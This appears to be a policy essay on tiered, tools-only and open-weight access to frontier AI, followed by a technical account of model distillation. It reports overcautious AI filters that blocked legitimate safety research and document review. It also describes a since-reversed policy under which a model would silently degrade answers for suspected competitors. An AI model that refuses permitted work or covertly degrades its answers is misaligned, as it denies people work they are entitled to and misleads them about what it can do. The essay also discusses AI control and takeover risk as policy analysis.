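Another way to close the gap is to keep the frontier within what the public can safely have. Anthony Aguirre proposes this in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI to replace people. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of the three. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and the Go program AlphaGo is extremely capable but only at Go. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier than those with one, so he would regulate them more heavily.

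The essay reinforces this with limits on computation. Aguirre suggests prohibiting any model trained with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP, or run at more than $10^{20}$ FLOP per second, until an international agreement raises the limits. A system below the limits that was strong in all three properties would need government approval before training, plus guarantees of control that he thinks nobody can yet give. He would also count the teacher's training compute towards a distilled student's total, which would prohibit small public models distilled from a frontier model above the training limit.

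In *Engineering the future*, the chapter on what to build instead, Aguirre argues that people would lose surprisingly little by waiting to build AGI. He says medical researchers need powerful instruments more than they need a data centre full of artificial researchers. He admits that some cures would come later and calls this a real loss. But people could still decide to build AGI once they knew how to control it, whereas they might not recover from building it too early.

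Aguirre agrees with supporters of tiered access on several points. He wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful tools for others to modify, and doubts that open weights would do much to spread power. He also lists "tiered access based on risk" among the ways to distribute AI's benefits more fairly. But he disagrees with them about the top tier, arguing that even governments and vetted companies should not have uncontrollable general systems, because such systems would take power from whoever built them.

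*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would use national laws to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Superintelligence here means AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from breaking the ban, and scientists would work out how to build transformative AI that stays under human control. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* that the 20-year figure is meant to force planners to check whether their measures would be enough. Other AI development would continue, so the public would have far more than basic chatbots. Miotti expects this development to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence.

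One condition of the plan is that no AI may improve another AI. A critic objected that this would give up too much. ControlAI answered that the rule covers only "found systems", meaning those produced by mathematical optimisation, and not hand-written software. The critic pointed out that this still includes ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. A strict reading might also forbid distillation, which uses one model's outputs to improve another.

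If everyone complied, the tools-only approach would satisfy the condition in *Beware delaying public deployment*, because developers would have no superhuman system to use in secret. If one company or government cheated, the gap between it and everyone else could be wider than under any of the other plans, since the others would have only tools. The approach therefore depends heavily on detecting violations. For this, Aguirre relies on large-scale training needing scarce chips from a handful of manufacturers. That helps for now, but a commenter on *A Narrow Path* argues that monitoring large data centres will not stop progress in algorithms, which reduces the computation a dangerous system needs.

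### Whether vetted outsiders would be enough

Supporters of tiered access can answer much of this by proposing to let independent researchers into the restricted tier. *Beware delaying public deployment* guesses that giving access to a limited group of outsiders would miss most of the benefits of a public release. It gives reasons to value public release but doesn't estimate how much of the benefit such a group could provide.

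*Model access for third-parties* makes the best case for the selected group. It wants auditors, academic laboratories, forecasters and groups building defences to have models as good as those that company employees use. It leaves open whether three to five organisations would capture most of the value or whether dozens more would keep adding to it. Its main concern is that a fixed delay does more harm as AI progress accelerates. Let $U(T)$ be the factor by which the best internal model speeds up work at time $T$, and let outsiders use models that are older by $\delta$. The insiders' advantage is then

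$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

If $U$ grows exponentially, this ratio stays constant. If it grows faster, the ratio rises even though the delay stays the same. In the essay's example, which uses an AI Futures forecast for software research, a three-month delay would leave insiders working about 1.4 times as fast as outsiders in June 2028, 9 times as fast in February 2029 and 20 times as fast that May. The forecast is speculative, and according to the essay, it probably overstates the gap for the kinds of work outsiders do. Still, a lag that seems harmless today could become serious if AI starts to speed up its own development.

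Vetted access can be better than public release for research on the models themselves. A commenter on the essay distinguishes using a model to speed up one's work from studying the model. Studying it may require retraining it or examining its internal activity, and ordinary hosted access often allows neither. A company could allow both much more safely for a few hundred trusted researchers than for everyone.

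In practice, vetted researchers have not always had that kind of access. The essay predicted that safeguards would not be a large obstacle, and its author reported hearing no complaints about refusals from safety researchers. Several replied that refusals were already a problem for them. One said that cybersecurity filters had become "a huge issue" for research on controlling AI systems. Another, who works on strategy, reported that Claude Fable, which Anthropic pitched as a safer version of Mythos, blocked requests to review documents. A third wrote that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, had no version of Fable without the strict filters on AI research. METR did get an unfiltered GPT-5.6 Sol for its pre-release evaluation, so companies can provide such access.

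Outsiders who depend on that choice may be reluctant to complain. In the same discussion, one participant argued that METR had good reason not to disclose any special access, because other groups would pester the companies for it. The participant added that the arrangement relied entirely on the companies' goodwill. Others strongly disagreed. A METR employee said its reports always state which version of a model it tested. Researchers would be in a stronger position if they had a right to access and companies could not withdraw it after a critical report.

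Vetted access could probably supply most of what public release offers to safety research, if enough people have it and the filters don't block their work. The GPT-5.6 preview had about 20 customers, far fewer than the ten thousand researchers Kokotajlo has in mind. Even giving access to that many researchers would do little to spread economic and political power, because someone would still have to choose them. If the companies and officials who use the strongest models also decide who may examine those models, the public has to trust their choice of examiners.

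## The case for open models and dispersed control

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can study, modify and run it without asking its developer, so nobody has to decide who may examine it. Supporters of open models want the public to have this freedom with capable models as well as small distilled ones. They argue that restriction concentrates power, that its advocates haven't proved the need for it, and that it won't last. These arguments are independent. For instance, someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may want restrictions before there is proof of harm and still doubt that they would last.

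### Power and the full model

The 2023 white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had ties to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for frontier models and suggested that developers might need licences. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, answered that such rules could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society. He argues that nobody can guarantee that people will use a general-purpose model harmlessly, just as nobody can guarantee this for a computer. A regulator who demands such a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. People with the full model can retrain it, inspect its internal activity, change its weights and use it to build a better model, so their advantage grows. Rival companies, governments and criminals then have a strong incentive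 to steal the weights or train their own model, while the law-abiding public is limited to the chat window.

Howard argues that licences would do the most damage in the situation that is supposed to justify them. If AI stops improving before it threatens anyone, licences would be unnecessary, but society could live with them. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licences would give it to a few companies and anyone who steals it from them.

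The argument assumes that power comes from having the weights. That was more plausible in 2023, when Howard put the cost of training a competitive model at about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could afford. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (June 2026), puts it in the billions. Running a model also takes expensive hardware. A start-up that downloads Kimi K3 needs a lot of it to use the model at all, while the owner of a large data centre can run many copies and let each one compute for longer. Publishing weights would spread some of the power that worries Howard, but much of it would stay with whoever owns the chips.

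Konwinski is more concerned about a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work with the best systems and on what, though he accepts that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Konwinski objects less to the policy itself than to Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to decide.

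The market is already concentrated. Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, which signed the July letter in defence of open weights. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also finds "meaningful concentration" among model developers and their infrastructure suppliers, but is unsure how demand will divide between open and closed models.

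Critics also fear that the largest companies will shape the safety rules to suit themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a risk of regulatory capture. Supporters of open weights have their own interests. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia gains from having many small builders who need chips, and that Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI itself added its name to the letter that Microsoft published, which had more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

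The best reply from defenders of tiers is that society can hold the gatekeepers to account without publishing the weights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and how someone denied access could appeal. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models under a published statute, whereas the US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified threshold. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address much of Konwinski's complaint but not Howard's, because customers would still be renting a limited version of what the company owns.

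Open weights may also do little about the concentration of power that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fears most. In a July company statement, he describes an authoritarian government that secretly trains the world's strongest model and gives it only to its army and security services. He thinks whether such governments' models have open weights is irrelevant to that danger.

### Who has to prove what

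In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures could not reduce. Brooks, who used to run public policy at the maker of Stable Diffusion, argues that a risk estimate should include how likely and how bad the harm is, and how confident anyone can be in the estimate. In August 2025 he thought confidence was low. That year's *International AI Safety Report* had found experts divided over the chance of losing control of AI, and had called AI's real-world effect on the development of pandemic pathogens unclear.

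Brooks also thinks lawmakers rely too heavily on a model's own safeguards. Banks can block a payment, software companies can fix a vulnerability, and suppliers can control the ingredients of a weapon. If those barriers hold, a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests adds less danger than a test of the model alone would suggest.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a restriction needs more justification if it anticipates harm that nobody has demonstrated, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking. An emergency order that kept strong models from the public would do all three. Kapoor and Narayanan also ask supporters of restriction where they would stop. If open weights are too dangerous, would the government also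 have to approve every hosted model, or control where AI researchers may travel?

Brooks' rule works only if evidence arrives while there is still time to act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives reason to doubt that it will, because AI capabilities change quickly while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect. Nobody can recall published weights, so proof of harm may come too late to restrict them. Brooks compares AI to speech, groceries, electricity and the web, which governments don't restrict without specific evidence. But shops can take contaminated food off their shelves, unlike published weights, which stay in circulation. His claim that the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages" also looks weaker now in cybersecurity, given Mythos Preview's results on the Firefox test.

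Testing before release can supply some of the missing evidence, and the two sides are closer on testing than they sound. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He wants mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Brooks could accept a requirement that frontier developers get outside evaluations, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision to release.

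The difference is likely to show when a test result is unclear. Brooks would favour publishing the weights by default, while a defender of tiers would withhold them until there was better evidence. Neither default is neutral, because the public could be exposed to a real danger or denied a harmless tool.

### Restriction that lasts only months

The most advanced model costs more to train each year, but any particular ability gets cheaper once someone has achieved it. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues that controls meant to prevent misuse would therefore become more invasive and less effective. A government can track who could build the most advanced system by watching a small number of huge data centres, but to stop a novice from hacking the power grid, it has to restrict a fixed level of ability. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster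 can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

Kapoor and Narayanan think non-proliferation, the effort to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, can delay that spread by a few months at most. They would focus instead on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cybersecurity, this means using AI to stage practice attacks on schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying researchers who report security flaws, not only those in tech companies' products. Against biological attacks, governments could improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials. They could also look for gaps in these defences by asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.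 These measures would work whether an attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

Kapoor and Narayanan draw precedents from computing. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory backdoors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Another example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software large numbers of inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became a standard tool for defenders, who have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

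Neither precedent fits today's strongest models very well. Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. A fuzzer finds a fault, but someone still has to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can do that step itself. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the internet's early years were painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly by default.

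*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise compares weights to encryption rather than to uranium centrifuges, and warns that closing access to open models moves the danger to places that are harder to see and govern. It proposes controlling computing hardware instead. Howard would probably object, because gamers own the same kind of chips that train models, and complete enforcement would mean monitoring personal computers.

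Resilience can replace restriction only if defences are ready by the time attackers have the capability. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that open releases can make society more resilient, but says net risk will fall only if defences spread faster than open models improve and reach attackers. Amodei doubts this will happen in biology. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a pandemic-level virus with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case.

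Supporters of tiers can also reply that a delay of a few months may be worthwhile. Toner calls the period between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Better forecasting and delayed release both lengthen it. She therefore supports keeping new frontier abilities out of open models for a while, but opposes trying to contain them indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restriction may help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. The futility argument is strong against a permanent limit on what the public can use, but much weaker against a short delay with a plan for using the time.

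It is uncertain whether anyone would use the time. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that a focus on keeping models from bad actors may divert money and political attention from improving cyber infrastructure. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that restriction is tempting because a president acting alone can restrict a company, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to give governments a selfish reason to build resilience. He argues that countries compete over AI's gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that copes well with failures could come out ahead of one with better models.

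### What users would lose

Companies and the public would lose less from being limited to distilled models if they could download them. A firm could then keep its data on its own machines and retrain the model for its own work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models under a licence meant to keep the recordings with the communities that provided them. It also describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. These are good arguments for owning a model, but a rule that allowed only small or narrow models would still permit the one on the phone.

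Private deployment of a strong model is harder to replace, as Hugging Face found when safeguards blocked its analysis of the July attack. Its head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, said that GLM-5.2 let the company contain the attack "very quickly", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Vetted access might have solved the problem, but only if someone had approved Hugging Face before it needed help. Confidentiality is another reason to run a model privately, since a customer of a hosted model must rely on the provider's promise to keep its records private.

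Companies and public bodies can adapt a model to their field or language by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own examples. By August 2025, according to Brooks, developers had shared more than 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These counts show a great deal of experimentation, but they don't show how many of the versions were useful or how many began with a large model. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Qwen. A weak starting model would limit what such programmes could achieve.

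Small firms also worry about cost and competition. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reports that more than 200 start-ups told the Trump administration in July that restricting foreign models could weaken them and create a monopoly. But the larger companies' letter recommends efficient, specialised models for most work and frontier models only for "genuine frontier problems". Toh and Jain say something similar about everyday use. The letter's signatories want customers, not regulators, to decide which problems need a stronger model.

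University researchers would lose the chance to study behaviour that appears only in the strongest systems. Konwinski says the universities behind many of AI's breakthroughs are already "essentially unable" to access the state-of-the-art systems built on their work. Hosted access can also mislead researchers. Under the policy Anthropic abandoned, a researcher whom the filter mistook for a competitor could have published the degraded answers as evidence of what the model can do. Downloaded weights don't change between experiments unless the researcher changes them. But open release helps only when developers choose to publish their models, and in 2026 the leading American laboratories kept their best ones closed.

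For other countries, the greatest loss would be independence. On 12 June 2026 the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. A foreign company with the weights of an equally capable model on its own servers could have kept working. RUSI expects such episodes to increase interest in national and regional models such as Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. It also sees an opening for China, since Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. If the United States exported only distilled models, some customers might change suppliers.

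Open weights don't guarantee independence either. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that Washington also considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, so US decisions could affect both a dependent country's American service and its Chinese fallback. It recommends that countries keep copies of weights they have obtained lawfully and the computing capacity to run them. A country without data centres can keep the weights but would have no capacity of its own to run them.

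### Why some supporters accept tiers

Few of these writers would publish everything. Brooks accepts restrictions on technology designed for unlawful misuse or with no other plausible use, and cites export controls on intrusion software and weapons control systems as precedents for targeted rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes tiers for releasing open-weight models, because others can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards.

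Biology is the hardest field for the open camp, because much of the camp's case relies on defenders outnumbering attackers. Howard argues that most people would use powerful models to create and protect. That helps when thousands of programmers can look for the same flaw and share the repair, but it helps less if one attacker can start a pandemic and a thousand defenders still need months to produce a vaccine. Howard would secure laboratories and equipment such as benchtop DNA printers, which he admits would be a big job but considers far less invasive than policing the world's computers. Someone who doubts that this could be done in time has a good reason to restrict models with dangerous biological abilities and leave most others open.

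### Neither unsafe release nor consolidated power

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* (June 2026), think the debate has left people choosing between two bad outcomes. Powerful open models could spread without adequate oversight, or a few laboratories could control the technology and supply most of the expertise on regulating it. They reject the compromise of giving the public weaker open models, arguing that it would avoid the safety problem but leave power where it was.

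Asawa and Gonzalez propose nonprofit institutions with enough money, computing power and talent to do frontier research in the public interest. These would train researchers and policymakers, study both capabilities and safety, and give governments technical advice from people who don't work for the companies being regulated. Trusted researchers would get secure access to the inner workings of frontier models, under rules that would prevent the laboratories from choosing who took part, what they studied or when their access ended. The institutions wouldn't have to publish weights or commercial secrets. They compare this arrangement to patents, which give an inventor temporary protection in return for disclosure, and to medicine, where a company can't approve its own drug.

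Konwinski, whom they thank for his comments, proposes a similar "research commons" and puts more emphasis on working in the open. He admits that even a well-funded commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would push it towards ideas those laboratories had overlooked.

Either institution could answer the complaint that vetted researchers depend on a company's goodwill, but it would still be a restricted tier, with a different gatekeeper deciding whom to trust. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that today's frontier laboratories arguably began with much the same mission, then added profit-making companies because of the cost of research. As a safeguard, they propose permanent support from governments, industry and philanthropists, but they don't say how much it would cost or what would stop those funders from influencing the research. The plan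 also does more to spread knowledge than economic power. A small firm would gain from better-informed regulation and published research, but it would still have to rent the strongest models from the same few companies.

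## How distillation works and how much general ability it keeps

The case for small public models depends on distillation producing a "student" model that handles everyday work well but falls clearly short of its "teacher", the frontier model it learns from, on the tasks that worry people. If the student keeps almost all of the teacher's ability, it is nearly a frontier model itself. Companies and the public get much less than its test scores suggest if it keeps only the abilities the usual tests measure. What it keeps depends on what it can learn from the teacher, how big it is and how long its tasks are.

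### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one of the more likely ones. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that comes next in a real text and treats every other token as equally wrong.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. In their example, an image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far smaller one, and the ratio reveals something about how the classifier generalises. They therefore trained the student model to match all of the teacher's probabilities.

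A confident teacher gives wrong answers such small probabilities that they hardly affect training. To fix this, Hinton and colleagues divided the model's raw scores, $z$, by a "temperature", $\tau$, before turning them into probabilities:

$$p_a(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{z_b/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. If $p$ stands for the teacher's softened probabilities and $q$ for the student's, training minimises the loss

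$$\mathcal{L} = -\tau^2 \sum_a p_a(\tau) \log q_a(\tau)$$

The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Softening the probabilities shrinks each correction by a factor of about $\tau^2$, so the loss is multiplied by $\tau^2$ to compensate.

Suppose a text begins "The vet examined the" and only three words can follow. The teacher's numbers match a worked example in *Distilling Word Embeddings* (2015), but the words and the student are invented.

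| Next word | Teacher, $\tau=1$ | Student, $\tau=1$ | Teacher, $\tau=3$ | Student, $\tau=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| horse | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| piano | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

The student gives the right word the highest probability, but it wrongly gives "piano" a higher probability than "horse" as the patient. If the real text continues with "dog", ordinary training can't detect this mistake, because the student and the teacher give "dog" the same probability. When the student is trained to match the teacher at $\tau = 1$, the mistake adds only 0.04 to the loss. At $\tau = 3$ it adds 0.34, so training corrects it about eight times as strongly.

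Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network misread 67 of 10,000 test images, and a smaller one misread 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it misread only 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they adjusted a setting that made the student too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits. Leaving a subject out of the training examples is therefore not a reliable way to keep a student from acquiring an ability. Suppressing the ability in the teacher first, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean, is probably safer.

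Softening doesn't always help. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) distilled language models with the same loss and got their best students without softening, at $\tau = 1$.

Matching probabilities requires the teacher's output scores for every candidate token, and the standard method also requires the two models to share a vocabulary. A company can read these scores from its own model, and anyone can read them from an open-weight model. Customers of a hosted model usually can't, because providers don't expose them, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

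### Training on the teacher's written answers

A developer who can't see the probabilities can still collect the teacher's answers and train the student on them like any other text. This works with any model that answers questions. Most people now call it distillation, although Lambert prefers "synthetic data". The student learns less from each token because the text contains only the word the teacher produced, not the alternatives.

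The best-documented example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company had an intermediate version of the model attempt each of a large set of problems several times, then kept only the correct, readable solutions. This produced about 600,000 samples in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other subjects. It then trained six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on the full set of roughly four billion tokens, which is very little by the standards of model training.

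The samples included reasoning as well as answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* calls such reasoning "especially valuable training data", and several companies now hide their models' reasoning, partly to prevent this kind of copying. A developer distilling its own model can still use the reasoning, so its small public model could be trained on better data than a rival's copy.

Even when a teacher's written answers include the working, they show the student how the teacher proceeds from a good start, but not what to do after the student makes a mistake. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) notes that a student can closely copy a teacher's style and still lack much of the teacher's competence.

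### Correcting the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write first. The student attempts a problem, the teacher gives its own probabilities at each point in the attempt, and training moves the student towards them. The improved student then makes another attempt. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual objective:

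$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{q,\,o \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, o_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the student's answer, and $o_{<t}$ is the part of that answer before token $t$. The student's probabilities are $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher's are $\pi_T$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far apart they are and is zero when they are identical.

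Suppose a student model solving a maths problem writes that 7 × 8 is 54. A correct solution from the teacher contains no such line, so it gives no help from that point on. In on-policy distillation, the teacher continues from the mistake and can give a high probability to words that correct it. But Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead after a bad start. Some versions that use less compute score only the token the student chose. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, training makes the token less likely but does little to show what should replace it.

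The order of the terms inside $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ matters when the student is too small to match the teacher completely. With the student first, the objective mainly penalises answers to which the teacher assigns low probability. A small student may then learn some of the teacher's approaches well and drop others. The loss in the three-word example puts the teacher first, which pushes the student to cover every answer the teacher might give, even if it also produces some poor answers that fall between the teacher's approaches. Two students of the same size and from the same teacher could therefore lose different abilities.

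This form of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, so it suits a company distilling its own model or an open-weight one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds it throughout the year's leading open models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent tasks, then merging them into one model by on-policy distillation. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also learn from several specialist teachers, more than ten in Nemotron's case. GLM-5 learns from an earlier version of itself to recover abilities that later training had damaged.

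Most of these teachers are no bigger than their students. They are copies of the same model with extra training in one field, so distillation here combines their abilities without producing a smaller model. A rule that gave the public access to "distilled models" without testing their capabilities would therefore include some developers' flagship models. Toh and Jain's tiers avoid this problem because they depend on what a model can do, not how it was made.

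Developers still use large teachers to produce small models. Google relied on distillation from a large teacher in the later training of Gemma 3, according to the model's technical report. Alibaba trains its small Qwen3 models by having a large model correct their own attempts. It says this takes about a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with a reward for success) and gives better results.

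### When a teacher helps, and when a better one hurts

A company making a small public model could also train it in the ordinary way, without a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, compared the two approaches using models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of text. They varied the size and training of both teacher and student, and measured each model's cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next in a text. They summarised the results in a formula:

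$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

The student's cross-entropy, $L_S$, equals the teacher's, $L_T$, plus a gap for imperfect imitation. The gap shrinks when the student has more parameters, $N_S$, or more training tokens, $D_S$ (the last bracket), and grows when the teacher is better (the middle factors). The middle factors also depend on $\tilde{L}_S$, the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments, and the formula predicts the results to within about 1%.

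A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but widens the gap. In an invented example, a teacher with a cross-entropy of 2.4 produces a gap of 0.2, so the student reaches 2.6. An improved teacher at 2.2 produces a gap of 0.3 and a student at 2.5. A still better teacher at 2.0 produces a gap of 0.6, which puts the student back at 2.6. Busbridge and colleagues observed this reversal, which researchers call the capacity gap. It depends on more than size, since a student with a larger training budget can benefit from a stronger teacher. In their experiments, the teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy.

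If the public tier has a fixed size limit, a better frontier model would therefore not automatically produce a better public one. A developer might get a better result by distilling from an older or weaker model. Lambert reports a similar problem with written answers, where a particular teacher sometimes makes the student worse for no obvious reason.

Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training if the student's training budget is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or has other uses. If a company would have to train a teacher just to make one student, training the small model directly is more efficient.

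Tiered access meets the condition about the teacher because the developer builds a frontier model for the restricted tier anyway. But with enough data or computing, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. A company with no frontier model could therefore produce an equally good small model by using more of either, and a ban on distillation would not by itself keep small models weak.

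These results cover only the first stage of training, on ordinary web text, and the largest model was far smaller than today's frontier models. Cross-entropy also doesn't directly measure how well a student model can fix a program or answer a medical question, so researchers need to test the students on such problems.

### What DeepSeek-R1's students kept

DeepSeek tested its students on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians; MATH, easier competition problems; GPQA, graduate-level science questions; and LiveCodeBench, programming problems. The table gives R1's scores, then the share of each score that its Qwen students reached, calculated from the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*.

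| | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1's score | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Share kept, 32 billion parameters | 91% | 97% | 87% | 87% |
| Share kept, 14 billion | 87% | 97% | 83% | 81% |
| Share kept, 7 billion | 70% | 95% | 69% | 57% |
| Share kept, 1.5 billion | 36% | 86% | 47% | 26% |

The largest of these students looks almost as good as R1, while the smallest keeps most of R1's score only on MATH, a test easy enough to hide large differences. R1 got 2.7% of the MATH problems wrong, the 32-billion-parameter student 5.7% and the smallest 16.1%. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore keeps 97% of R1's score but makes about twice as many mistakes. GPQA scores overstate the ability of weak models because each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. The smallest student scored 33.8%, which is 47% of R1's score but only 19% when counting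 just the points above guessing.

A high share of the teacher's score also doesn't show how much the student learned from the teacher. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of distillation, and it scored 91.6% on MATH, or 94% of R1's score. The distilled version did only slightly better on MATH, but on AIME, a harder test, it scored 72.6% against 47.0%.

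A newer experiment with Google's models shows the same thing. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes tuning a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to be easier to learn from, then distilling it into a 4-billion-parameter one. Distillation raised the student's score on common-sense questions only from 86% to 88% of the tuned teacher's, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, from 55% to 63%.

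The 32-billion-parameter student has about 5% as many parameters as R1, but it uses nearly as many for each token. R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses only about 37 billion of them per token, because it sends each token through a few specialised parts of the network. The student therefore needs much less memory than R1, which matters to someone running it on their own machine, but it saves much less computation. It would also just fit under the 5% cap that Upadhyay and colleagues propose for public analogs. At the bottom of their range, 0.5%, an analog of R1 would have 3.4 billion parameters, and the scores of the two smallest students suggest that it would lose a lot of ability.

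Users can recover some of the loss by using more computation. When the 7-billion-parameter student answered each AIME problem 64 times and the testers took its most common answer, its score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%. This is higher than R1's score from a single attempt, though R1 also improves with repeated attempts. The method works when answers are short and easy to compare, and would be harder to use on a legal brief or a large piece of software. Still, a regulator who tested a public model only once per question could seriously underestimate its ability.

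DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the students after distillation, and says that adding it could improve them substantially. The table therefore doesn't show the best performance models of these sizes could reach, even with early-2025 methods.

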